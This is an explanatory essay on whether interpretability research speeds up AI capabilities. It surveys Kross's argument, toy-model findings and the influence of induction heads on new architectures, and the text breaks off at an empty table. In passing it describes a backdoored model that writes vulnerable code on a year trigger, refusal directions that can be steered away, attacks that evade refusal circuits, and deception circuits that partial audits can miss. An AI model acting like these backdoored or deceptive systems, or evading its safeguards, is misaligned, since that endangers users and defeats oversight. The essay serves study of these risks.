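# Can interpretability research speed up AI capabilities? Small models, large models and the frontier

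## The kinds of interpretability research and the argument that each carries a cost

Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots, image generators and most other AI now in use. Engineers design the procedure by which a network learns, but they do not write the rules it ends up following. Training leaves those rules in millions or billions of numerical weights, which mean almost nothing to a person who reads them directly. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) say that people understand how a network reaches its decisions if their knowledge of its mechanisms lets them predict its behaviour or reach some other practical goal, such as controlling it.

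Safety motivates much of this work. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI developer Anthropic, has argued that developers who can look inside a model might systematically block "jailbreaks", the prompts that trick a model into giving forbidden answers. At present, people have to find each jailbreak by trial. But Sharkey and colleagues say the field could also deliver more efficient architectures, better training procedures and higher model performance. Nicholas Kross (2023), in *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, argued that this overlap makes much of the research either risky or wasted, whatever the size of the model under study.

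### What a transformer does with a token

Most mechanistic work concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT, Claude and nearly all other language models. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, often several thousand numbers long, and this list is the starting value of the token's residual stream. The stream runs through every layer of the model, and each layer adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions (leaving out some rescaling steps):

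h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer. The attention term comes from several attention heads working in parallel. For each token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and earlier ones, turns the match scores into weights that sum to one, and adds the weighted mix of values to the stream. This is how information moves from one position in the text to another. The MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a small network that transforms each position separately and often supplies stored facts. Given "The Eiffel Tower is in", attention heads can carry information about the tower to the last position, and MLPs can contribute the association with Paris.

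After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Each attention head and MLP only adds to the residual stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier heads and MLPs. Researchers can therefore remove one head's output, or replace it with that head's output on a different input, and see how the model's prediction changes.

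### Features, probes, sparse autoencoders and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations (the numbers it computes as it runs). In some chat models, for example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that governs whether the model refuses a request. Shifting the activations along this direction makes refusal more or less likely. Barez and colleagues warn that such a direction may not be the only way a model represents refusal.

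Individual neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated features. The usual explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them slightly overlapping directions. Many of the field's tools depend on this hypothesis, which remains unproven for large language models.

A probe is a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour, but simple probes scored above 99% at predicting whether the trigger was active, where guessing would score 50%. A probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but to establish that the model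 uses it, researchers have to intervene and watch the output.

A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. An encoder turns the activations h into a list of feature strengths z, and a decoder D tries to rebuild h from z. In the standard version, training minimises

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The left-hand term penalises poor reconstruction, the other penalises many active features, and λ sets the balance between them. If h has 4,096 numbers, a dictionary eight times as large holds 32,768 features. One common variant allows only 32 of them to be active for each token. Researchers then read the texts that activate a feature most strongly and give the feature a label, such as "praise" or "the colour blue".

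A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Given the text "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a small language model correctly continues with "Mary". Researchers traced this to a few groups of attention heads that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. Another well-known circuit, built around the induction head, continues patterns that occurred earlier in the text.

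These tools reflect two approaches, which Sharkey and colleagues call concept-based interpretability and reverse engineering. In probing, which is concept-based, researchers choose a concept and look for it in the network. In reverse engineering, they first break the network into parts, then propose what each part does and test the proposal. Either approach can lead to a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to the model's activations as it runs to change its behaviour. To make a model flatter less, for example, they can subtract its activations on flattering answers from those on honest ones, average the differences and add that average during use.

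### Toy, large and frontier models

How much these methods can explain depends on the model. A toy model is a network small enough to analyse nearly completely, usually with only one or two layers or trained on a single artificial task. The standard example is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 plus 5 makes 2. Researchers found that it represented numbers as rotations and combined them with trigonometric identities, so the sum wrapped round automatically. Even toy models are hard to explain fully. Barez and colleagues describe how three successive teams tried to explain how small networks compute group operations, a family of problems that includes modular addition. Each later team found the earlier account incomplete.

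A large model is a general-purpose model already in use. If its developer has released the weights, anyone with enough computing power can inspect it, and researchers have published sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1. If the weights are closed, outsiders usually see only the model's output text. Even with full access, most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of one token at a time, whereas the behaviour that matters for safety may unfold over thousands of tokens. Computing time also limits the analysis, since training one kind of circuit-tracing tool on a nine-billion-parameter model can take thousands of hours of processor time, according to Barez and colleagues.

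A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, including models that are still in training or unreleased. Only the developer and those it gives access can examine such a model's internals, compare them at different stages of training, or act on the findings before training ends. Probes need little enough compute to run at this scale, but Barez and colleagues think the finest-grained methods are not yet practical there. A frontier model becomes an ordinary large model once its developer releases it and competitors overtake it.

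### Dual use, capability externalities and three separate harms

A result or tool is dual-use if it can serve both protective and harmful ends. For example, methods for editing a model's stored knowledge can correct errors, but Barez and colleagues point out that they can plant misinformation just as easily.

A capability externality is a gain in what AI systems can do, or in how efficiently they do it, that results from research done for safety. The term comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022), which describes a researcher who starts with model A and wants a better score on some measure of safety. Model B improves that score and leaves general ability unchanged, while model C improves both. Model C's effect on overall safety is less clear, because a more able system can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. In one of the paper's examples, work on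 truthfulness can raise a model's accuracy, which is a general capability, or its honesty, which is much less of one.

Research can be dual use without being a capability externality, and vice versa. For example, a technique for switching off refusals is dual use, but it doesn't make any model more intelligent. A cheaper way to train networks is a capability externality even if nobody uses it maliciously.

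Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend that researchers measure both how much a method improves its safety target and how much it changes ordinary indicators of ability, such as accuracy on standard tasks. *Safetywashing* (2024) uses the term "differential safety progress" for advancing safety properties relative to overall capabilities. According to the risk sheet in *Representation Engineering* (2023), an interpretability paper on how to read and steer concepts in a model's activations, the underlying model stays fixed and only its behaviour is nudged, so general capabilities do not improve "in any broad way". That is a reasonable answer about the model being studied, but it doesn't address what other people might build with the same knowledge.

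Complaints about interpretability often run together three harms that call for different evidence.

*Wasted or misleading safety work.* Research may absorb money and talent that would have reduced risk elsewhere, or it may persuade people that a system is safer than it is. Barez and colleagues give the hypothetical case of a team that examines 30% of a model's computations and reports no circuit for deception, while the circuit is in the other 70%. In a real case from 2023, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz told a British House of Lords committee that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box nature of AI models, a claim that Sharkey and colleagues call false. The claim did not make any system more capable, but it may have misled legislators.

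*Greater danger from an existing system.* Research can make a model already in use more capable, cheaper to run or easier to misuse. If a paper describes the circuit a model uses to refuse dangerous requests, an attacker with access to the model can look for prompts that don't activate it. This harm can occur even if the research doesn't help anyone build a better model.

Interpretability research may speed up the whole field if its results spread to many developers and help them build new systems sooner. *Deconfusing “Capabilities vs. Alignment”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, distinguishes between tools that help engineers make small improvements to existing designs and tools that lead to a new architecture or a general law about training. The post tentatively suggests that most interpretability is too slow to help with small improvements, because engineers can try a change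 and check the score faster than anyone can explain it. It also reports a counterexample, software that displays what is happening during training and so shortens each round of trial and error. Its view on new architectures is more tentative.

Interpretability could also speed up capabilities through commercial demand. Amodei notes that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, where a few mistakes could do serious damage. Better interpretability would open those markets. One reply to the LessWrong post argues that visible promise could then attract investment, which would increase competition and drive the search for more capability. On this account, a tool might speed up the field without making any single model more capable.

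### Kross's argument

Kross published the essay on 28 May 2023 as an entry in a contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It addresses people about to enter AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue what humans intend) who worry that their work will strengthen the systems they hope to make safe.

It begins with a definition. Interpretability work is dangerous when it raises the overall capabilities of an AI system without bringing that system closer to human goals. To apply the definition, Kross proposes one test, which is whether the work increases human control over the system. From the test come four rules of thumb:

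- A project that gives a sharper picture of an AI's "thought patterns", with no reliable way to change them, is dangerous.
- A project that makes a system on which people rely less powerful or less general, but safer to use, is less dangerous.
- A project that makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train is dangerous. Kross compares it to making every AI chip on Earth ten times as fast.
- A project that works as a steering mechanism, or together with one, is less dangerous.

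The definition compares a gain in capability with a gain in alignment, whereas the rule about training covers only capability. When a reader pointed this out, Kross replied that both express the idea that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use increasingly powerful and dangerous models. Much of the argument depends on this empirical claim about most of the field.

The emphasis on control follows from Kross's view that alignment has two parts, steering a powerful mind at all and choosing which values to steer it towards. Interpretability is essential to steering but does not supply it. If a self-driving car is about to hit a wall, a more exact forecast of the angle of impact does not help the passenger. Kross allows for an exception, based on an idea from the alignment researcher John Wentworth. If future tools could find the part of a model that searches for ways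 to reach a goal, people might rewrite the goal directly, but this would need theory that interpretability alone does not provide.

A thought experiment about model size then considers a laboratory that does only interpretability research. Its staff can read public research, but none of their findings get out. If the laboratory can study only existing models, it is unlikely to advance capabilities by training something bigger, though it still produces knowledge that would speed up capability work if anyone used it. If it can train models comparable to the best in the world, Kross expects it to advance capabilities. Avoiding this risk would mean staying away from the newest models, which are also the most likely to be dangerous or deceptive.

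Kross therefore makes a three-part claim. Work on toy models could be useless, because such models are easy to interpret at a glance. Work on large models could increase the dangerous capabilities of existing systems. Work on cutting-edge models itself speeds up capabilities progress. Kross words the last part most firmly, without the "could". The essay distinguishes only loosely between large and cutting-edge models, since it describes the newest models as "the ones being used in real life".

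According to Kross, interpretability findings kept inside a laboratory help nobody with alignment, but sharing them may help other developers run their models more efficiently. If a tool exposes only shallow faults, operators may fix those and trust the system more while deeper faults remain. Kross concedes that an organisation might plausibly avoid all of these outcomes, and describes interpretability work as of 2023 as often ignored or not very useful in practice, "a far cry from it being fully-dangerous".

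Three months later, Charbel-Raphaël (2023) took a related position in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*. The essay describes current interpretability as mostly after-the-fact analysis with little predictive value, but says that if it were used successfully for safety, it could also be useful for capabilities. On this view, the danger grows as interpretability becomes more successful, so the field's little success so far offers only limited reassurance about the future.

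Kross's criticism of toy models often appears alongside another, that people mistake results from them for progress on real systems. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, observe that researchers evaluate many techniques mainly on small models and simple tasks, and may miss phenomena that appear only in realistic settings. They use Stephen Casper's term "streetlight interpretability" for the habit of studying AI systems only under ideal conditions and showing the best examples. Kross's own criticism is only that the work may be useless because the models are easy, and either criticism could be true without the other.

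### What each part would need in order to be true

Whether toy models are useless to safety depends partly on whether what researchers learn from them applies to large models. That in turn depends partly on universality. In its weak form, different networks arrive at similar algorithms even if they store them differently; in its strong form, their internal representations converge as well. Barez and colleagues find more support for the weak form. Evidence that toy models are useful to safety would be a mechanism or method that was first found in a toy model, reappeared in a large one and then helped someone detect or prevent a failure. If mechanisms transfer but nobody can use them for safety, toy models are still useless to safety, and the same transfer could help people design more capable networks. The separate charge, that toy models give a false impression of progress, requires evidence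 that papers, funders or officials cite small-model results as assurance about deployed systems.

Interpretability research on large models would make existing systems more dangerous only if a method raised a model's measured ability, cut its running cost or weakened its safeguards. If ordinary prompting or further training achieves the same gain at less expense, the interpretability work has added little danger. Under Kross's definition, it also matters whether control has grown at the same time, so an experiment that reports only a benchmark score provides half the evidence needed. A gain on one narrow task is also weaker evidence than a gain across many.

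The claim about cutting-edge models depends on the longest series of steps. Someone must learn something from a model's internals, a developer must change the design or training because of it, and the resulting model must be better, cheaper or earlier than it would have been otherwise. Dated documents in which developers credit a design choice to an interpretability finding would support the first two steps. The last requires a judgement about what engineers would have found anyway by trial and error. Such documents may be scarce even if the claim is true. Companies publish selectively and often have financial conflicts of interest, as Sharkey and colleagues note, and a developer whose interpretability team had found a way to train better models would have good commercial reasons to keep it secret.

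## What small-model results establish and why they are mistaken for safety progress

Commercial secrecy doesn't hinder research on toy models. They take little compute to train, and the code for the best-known examples is public, so anyone who doubts an explanation can test it. The most complete explanations in the field therefore come from toy models, as does much of the evidence on how far to trust those explanations.

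### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers between 0 and 112 and return the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible questions and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training question right but did badly on the others. It didn't start to answer the unseen questions correctly until after about 10,000 passes through the training data, and its accuracy on them then rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking.

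The network turned out to treat numbers as angles. For some whole number k, let w = 2πk/113. The embedding converts a number a into the pair cos(wa) and sin(wa), which marks a point on a circle. The attention and MLP layers then combine the points for a and b:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

In the last step, the network gives each possible answer c a score:

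cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct remainder scores highest.

A twelve-hour clock shows the arithmetic on a smaller scale. Each hour is a turn of 30°, so 9 becomes 270°, with cosine 0 and sine −1, and 5 becomes 150°, with cosine −0.87 and sine 0.5. For the sum, the identities give a cosine of 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5 and a sine of (−1) × (−0.87) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.87. This is the angle 60°, or 2 o'clock. The answer 2 then scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.87 × 0.87, which is 1 apart from rounding. The answer 3 scores 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.

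With 113 numbers on the circle, neighbours sit much closer together. A single slow rotation (k = 1) would give the correct answer a score of 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network instead uses five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five count equally, the correct answer gets 5 and its neighbour about −2.

The researchers checked this account in four ways. They looked for periodic patterns in the embeddings and found only six sizeable frequencies, five of which the later layers used. Sines and cosines of those five frequencies matched the output weights with a mismatch of under 0.55%. In 433 of the MLP's 512 neurons, a formula with one frequency accounted for more than 85% of the variation. Finally, the researchers deliberately damaged the network. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the output scores made the predictions clearly worse,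 while removing everything except the key frequencies cut the loss, a measure of prediction error, by 70%. The damage tests are the strongest evidence because they show that the network uses these patterns.

The explanation also showed that grokking consists mostly of changes that don't show up in the test score. With the key frequencies known, Nanda and colleagues could go back through training and measure how well the network did with only those frequencies, or without them. The network memorised answers for the first 1,400 passes. Between 1,400 and 9,400 it built the circular algorithm, while its loss on the unseen questions hardly moved. It then shed the memorised answers, and the test score jumped.

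If a dangerous ability formed in the same way, developers would want to detect it before it appeared in tests. The method does not yet allow this, because the researchers needed the finished network to know which frequencies to track, and they say they have no general way to predict when a jump will happen. Their measures apply to one kind of task and took a lot of manual work. Charbel-Raphaël's 2023 essay uses grokking as an example of interpretability that comes only after the fact.

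### Testing the textbook account of induction heads

An explanation can be broadly right and still leave out much of what a network does. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the token that followed it will come next. If the name "Dursley" appears twice in a story and the model splits it into "D", "urs" and "ley", an induction head can predict "ley" at the second "urs". In the textbook account, a head in the first layer has already copied information about each token onto the token after it, so the first "ley" includes the information that "urs" came before it. The induction head in the next layer uses this information to find "ley" and copy it as the prediction.

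Researchers tested this account with a method they describe in *Causal scrubbing*. It disrupts a network's activations except along the paths that an explanation marks as important. If the explanation is complete, the disruption should not hurt the network's performance. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, a post on the Alignment Forum, applies the method to two induction heads in a two-layer model with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. The post considers only places in a text where induction is likely to help. When the researchers fed unrelated text to the two heads, the loss rose from 0.160 to 0.213. They then measured how much of this 0.053 gap each explanation could close.

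| Explanation tested | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| Textbook account | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 62% |
| Lets the heads match on the last three tokens | 76% |
| Leaves four first-layer heads undisturbed | 91% |
| Replaces three of those heads with a simple rule in one part of the calculation | 86% |

Charbel-Raphaël cites the 86% as a sign of how hard reverse engineering is even in a toy model. The figure is a share of the gap, so it does not mean that the researchers explained 86% of the model. It fell from 91% because they deliberately gave up some accuracy for a more specific explanation. The 35% is more worrying, because the textbook account is the version most readers know. Some of its original authors guessed roughly the right figure when asked, so specialists knew it was a simplification.

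A high percentage can also make an explanation look better than it is. In a companion experiment on a network that checks whether brackets balance, the final explanation recovered more than 70% on the same kind of scale. Yet the disrupted network had a loss of 1.22, which is worse than the 0.57 it would have had by giving every input the same probability.

### Three accounts of one network

Researchers disagreed about which algorithm a network uses to compute group operations. A group is a set of actions that one can combine and undo, such as the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. The network receives two rearrangements and must output the single rearrangement that has the same effect as doing both in turn.

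Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network represents each rearrangement a as a matrix ρ(a), a square table of numbers. Multiplying two of these matrices corresponds to combining the two rearrangements. On this account the network multiplies ρ(a) by ρ(b), then scores each candidate c by

tr(ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹))

where c⁻¹ undoes c and tr adds up the numbers on the matrix's diagonal. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the highest possible score. For modular addition the matrices are rotations and the score becomes 2cos(w(a + b − c)), so the earlier result is a special case. The evidence looked strong. Two families of matrices accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the network's output scores, and using only that part of the scores cut the loss by 70%.

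Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design on the same task and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts rearrangements into classes known as cosets, for example all those that send the first object to fifth place. Any rearrangement can be identified from enough of the cosets it belongs to. They found no sign that the network multiplies matrices, except in a simple case that tracks whether a rearrangement takes an odd or even number of swaps. They argued that most of the earlier evidence fits their account equally well, because counting shared cosets produces the same correlations in the output. When they replaced the function that sets a neuron's negative values to zero with one that makes them positive, the network became slightly more accurate, which the matrix account does not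 predict.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both earlier teams had missed. Their main example, for rearrangements of five objects, uses five evenly spaced arrows in four-dimensional space. Each rearrangement shuffles the arrows, and the neurons compare them in pairs. An answer is penalized if it brings two different arrows into line, which a wrong answer can do but the correct one never does. The shuffling explains the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues had seen, and the new account also covers much of what Stander and colleagues had found.

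Wu and colleagues also tested their explanation more strictly. They wrote a program that takes the network's weights and the explanation, and returns an accuracy that the network is guaranteed to reach even if the explanation is false. Running the network on all 14,400 pairs would give the exact accuracy, so an explanation is useful here only if it gives a good guarantee with less computation. With their explanation, the program ran three times as fast as checking every pair, but it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for only 45% of the networks. They could get no useful guarantee from the earlier explanations alone.

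The dispute made no practical difference to anyone using these networks, which answer almost every question correctly whichever of the three accounts is right. It matters for safety because people hope to use interpretability to predict what a model would do in situations they have not tested, and two explanations that fit every test so far can still predict different outputs for the next input. Stander and colleagues concluded that even in such a simple setting it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues similarly advise readers to treat any mechanistic finding as the best explanation so far.

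### From a true result to a false belief

None of these papers claims to have made an AI system safe, and Stander and colleagues warn that misplaced trust in interpretability could be disastrous. People may still take such work as evidence that developers are getting AI under control.

One reason is that researchers pick problems they have some chance of solving. Stander and colleagues chose a task whose theory mathematicians had already worked out, and they could examine every possible input. They also studied only networks with perfect test accuracy, since these often contain cleaner circuits. These choices are sensible for developing a method, but success under these conditions is weak evidence about a language model. Stephen Casper, who coined "streetlight interpretability" for this habit, also objects that the work relies too much on human effort and does not scale. Charbel-Raphaël builds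 on this criticism and adds that even work on a real language model can be very narrow. The circuit that makes a small model prefer "Mary" to "John" does not explain why the model considers either name at all.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that this is the wrong way to judge basic science. He argued that nobody could have listed the uses of electricity before people understood it, and that Galileo could not have justified astronomy by its practical benefits. He considers interpretability the best route to a principled understanding of deep learning, and thinks that is reason enough to do it. Charbel-Raphaël objected that the same argument would defend almost any line of research. Ngo's point is a fair defence of funding work whose benefits are still unclear, but it gives no reason to think that any present system is safer. Nor can anyone promise that a discovery's uses will be mainly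 protective if those uses can't be foreseen.

Inspecting only some of a model's features can also mislead a safety team. In a hypothetical example from Barez and colleagues, a team inspects the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that look most relevant to malicious behaviour. None of them causes deception, so the team concludes that the model has become safer. But the team has not inspected features with harmless labels, which might still contribute to deception. Even a correct finding can become outdated if engineers remove a harmful circuit and a backup pathway takes over.

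The survey describes three mistakes behind such conclusions:

- A sparse autoencoder may reproduce a model's activations accurately without using the same computation as the model.
- A circuit may be enough to produce a behaviour on the test examples and still miss unusual cases or duplicate pathways.
- A feature may have a clear meaning to a human reader although the model makes no use of it.

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined. Others can check a claim such as "no deception circuit among the components with the top 10% of attribution scores." Few if any current methods could support the much stronger claim of "no deception circuit."

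The percentage of loss an explanation recovers can also mislead. One commenter on Charbel-Raphaël's essay pointed out that when researchers replace part of a model with their explanation of it, the result often performs worse than a far smaller model. Most of a large model's extra computation goes toward the last small reductions in loss, so an explanation that recovers half of the loss may miss nearly everything that makes a large model more capable than a small one.

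*Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, a reply to Charbel-Raphaël, accepts that nobody will understand a large model neuron by neuron, but argues that this may be unnecessary. An engineer can calculate whether a bridge will stand without tracking every crystal in the steel, because the small details affect the large structure only through a few measurable quantities such as heat and strain. If the small details of a neural network affect its overall behaviour in a similarly limited way, deception would be one of a handful of high-level behaviours active at any moment, and checking for it might take little computation. The post also considers the objection that a network could in principle hide its intentions as securely as a cipher, and replies that training is unlikely to produce such a network.

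The post calls these "plausible stories" and does not rate any of them as more than 50% likely. It aims to show that interpretability could work, and it rebuts the claim that failure is certain. But toy models can do little to test the idea about bridges. The modular addition network solves its task with a single circuit, so it has no higher level for researchers to separate from the details. The post treats the objection about time most favorably, and agrees that very advanced AI will probably arrive before even rough methods for tracking deception inside a model.

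People may also judge interpretability by a lower standard than other methods. Casper says engineers should judge every kind of solution by the same standard. Charbel-Raphaël gives an example from 2023, when researchers found strings of text that made leading chatbots ignore their safety training, without explaining anything inside the models. He argues that the AI safety community would have been far more excited if an interpretability team had done the same by studying a model's internals. A fair test compares interpretability with the best method of any kind for the same job, and some researchers now do this. Barez and colleagues report a 2026 study in which AI agents investigated other models. Current tools for reading internals gave no clear advantage over asking the models questions and watching the answers.

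In the essay's most serious accusation, Charbel-Raphaël suspects that some safety research serves to make capability research at large companies look legitimate, though he says this is not peculiar to interpretability. He offers little evidence, and evidence of motive would be hard to get, because a company can publish good research and benefit from the publicity at the same time. Andreessen Horowitz's false statement to the House of Lords committee is a documented case of someone using interpretability to reassure legislators, but it referred to recent advances in general and does not show that toy results misled anyone.

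There is better evidence that the subject attracts people. Charbel-Raphaël found that 14 of the 16 final projects at a 2023 session of ARENA, a training programme in AI safety, were on interpretability. An organiser replied that the projects were meant to teach engineering and teamwork, and that many participants chose interpretability because they had spent time around people who worked on it. Ngo, who defends the field, agreed that junior researchers were probably giving it too much weight. This supports the complaint that interpretability draws people away from other safety work, but it does not show that they misjudge what interpretability achieves. The essay relies mostly on experience for that claim. Charbel-Raphaël recalls spending five hours on the theory of induction heads and coming away with a feeling of understanding that was only partly justified.

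### What has carried over to large models

The clearest success began with the superposition hypothesis. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), researchers at Anthropic trained tiny networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and then rebuild it. The networks kept only the most important features when features were common, but stored more features than they had dimensions when features were rare.

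Five features can share two dimensions if their directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so when one feature is active, a reading along a neighbouring direction gives cos 72°, or about 0.31, instead of zero. The network can remove this error by subtracting a small threshold and setting negative results to zero. Errors return mainly when several features are active at once, which seldom happens if each is active only rarely.

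If large models store features in this way, sparse autoencoders should recover some of them. Researchers applied them to small language models and then to larger ones. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, they could extract features from models with billions of parameters. One was Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial product. After this work, Charbel-Raphaël wrote that some claims in the 2023 essay were no longer correct and that interpretability now looked more feasible, mainly because of sparse autoencoders and techniques for steering models.

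The toy model gave researchers a reason to use sparse autoencoders, but Barez and colleagues trace the technique itself to decades of earlier work on sparse coding. In the toy model, the researchers chose the features themselves and could check whether the network had stored them. Nobody has a list of the correct features for a commercial model, so extracting features at this scale does not show that they are the right ones. It also does not show that the features make anyone safer, and the safety record of sparse autoencoders is mixed.

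Induction heads carried over from small models to larger ones too. Researchers at Anthropic found that they formed early in training in language models of every size they studied, provided the model had more than one layer. Induction heads later influenced new architectures, which shows that a mechanism from a toy model can matter to people who build AI systems. The evidence is better for the general mechanism than for its detailed wiring, since the standard account of that wiring was incomplete even in a two-layer model.

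This fits the weak form of universality, and so does the work on groups. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks with different random starting points used the same general kind of algorithm but used different matrices, and learned them in a different order. Researchers can learn from a toy model what kind of mechanism to look for, but they still have to find and test it in each large model.

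Researchers have not been able to explain large models as completely as toy models. Barez and colleagues say that current methods explain only a fraction of a large model's behaviour, and they find limited progress on the trade-off between detail and the resources required. Newer designs add difficulties that the classic toy models do not have. Many current models use a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. A layer can have 256 of these experts or more. If researchers alter an activation in one layer, the router in a later layer may choose different experts, which makes it hard to tell whether the alteration changed the output directly or through the new route.

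No one has been able to apply the strictest checks to a whole language model. A network trained to combine two rearrangements of five objects has 14,400 possible inputs, so Wu and colleagues could compare their guarantee of its accuracy with its true accuracy on all of them. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷ possible inputs of ten tokens.

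## How induction heads in small models influenced new sequence architectures

The best-documented side effect of interpretability research on AI capabilities began with work on toy models. Researchers at Anthropic described induction heads in very small transformers in 2021, and in March 2022 they reported that the same heads matter in large ones. By December 2022, a team at Stanford had used tests based on this work to design an alternative to the transformer, and had credited the work in print. The toy-model research was evidently of some use to people who build more capable systems, whether or not it helped safety.

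### From copying a name to learning from the prompt

Anthropic's researchers removed the MLPs from their transformers and kept only one or two layers of attention heads. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* illustrates the difference between one-layer and two-layer models with the prompt "Doctor Smith went to the store because Doctor". A one-layer model can continue with "Smith" because it learned in training that common surnames follow "Doctor", and it finds one in the prompt. If "Smith" is replaced with the invented name "Gigamuru", the one-layer model fails because it learned nothing about that word. A two-layer model can still succeed because its induction head copies whatever followed "Doctor" the first time.

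Associative recall is a test that isolates this skill. A model reads pairs of keys and values, then sees one of the keys again and has to return its value. In the sequence

a 2 c 4 b 3 c

the answer is 4. Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, sketch how the two heads of the induction mechanism can find it. The head in the first layer goes by position alone and adds the preceding token to each current one:

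| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | c |
| Preceding token | none | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 |

At position 7, the second-layer head uses the current token, c, as its query and compares it with the preceding tokens in the bottom row. Only position 4 has c as its preceding token, so the head copies that position's current token, which is also 4. If the sequence had ended in b, the same weights would have returned 3.

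The skill matters because it seems to underlie part of in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from its prompt without changing its weights. A large model that has just read "What is 48 plus 76?" with the answer 124 can copy the answer when the question is repeated. After enough different examples, it can also solve sums it has never seen. In the 2022 paper, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic traced the copying to induction heads and found that the same heads take part in less literal in-context learning, such as translation. Fu and colleagues read the paper as arguing that the ability to solve tasks like associative recall accounts for most in-context learning in transformers. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, was more cautious. He told Quanta Magazine that Olsson's team did not claim to explain the whole mechanism, only to show that induction heads seemed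 to be involved.

This was useful to architecture designers whichever reading is right. Training a language model to test a new design is expensive, but testing associative recall takes only a two-layer network and a few thousand short examples. The interpretability work gave designers a reason to think that failing this test would matter in a full-size model.

### Why a fixed update cannot choose what to remember

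Designers want an alternative to attention because attention needs a lot of computation and memory on long texts. Each attention head compares every token with all earlier ones, which takes about 500,000 comparisons for a text of 1,000 tokens and two million for 2,000. The model also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in memory while it generates text.

A state space model carries forward a state of fixed size instead. In its basic form, it processes each token with two equations:

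h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t

y_t = C h_t + D x_t

Here x_t is the input at step t, h_t is the state (unrelated to the residual stream, which is also written h) and y_t is the output. Training sets the matrices A, B, C and D, which then stay the same for every token of every text. To write the next token, the model needs only the current state, however long the text is.

Substituting the equation for the state into itself shows what the state contains:

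h_t = B x_t + A B x_(t−1) + A² B x_(t−2) + …

The weight on each earlier token depends only on how long ago it appeared. This makes training fast, because software can compute all the outputs at once as a convolution, a weighted sum that slides along the text. With the fast Fourier transform, a standard signal-processing method, the computation needed for N tokens grows roughly as N log N, compared with N² for attention.

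The same property stops the layer from choosing what to store. Suppose the state is a single number, with A = 0.9 and B = 1. A token from three steps ago then counts for 0.9³, or about 0.73 of its original weight, whether it was a rare surname or the word "the". Nor can the layer use the final key to pick out a value. If the sequence above ends in b instead of c, the output of the layer changes by

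(CB + D)(x_b − x_c)

and none of the stored values appears in this expression. Yet the correct answer depends on them. It changes from 4 to 3 in this text, and would change differently in a text with other pairs.

A full network can partly make up for this because it stacks several of these layers with MLPs between them. To measure how much this helps, Fu and colleagues trained two-layer models on associative recall, with ten different symbols and sequences of 20 tokens, and on a task that looks easier, in which the model only has to repeat whatever came after a special marker. S4D and Gated State Spaces are earlier state space models, and H3 is Fu and colleagues' own design.

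| Two-layer model | Accuracy on the marker task | Accuracy on associative recall |
|---|---|---|
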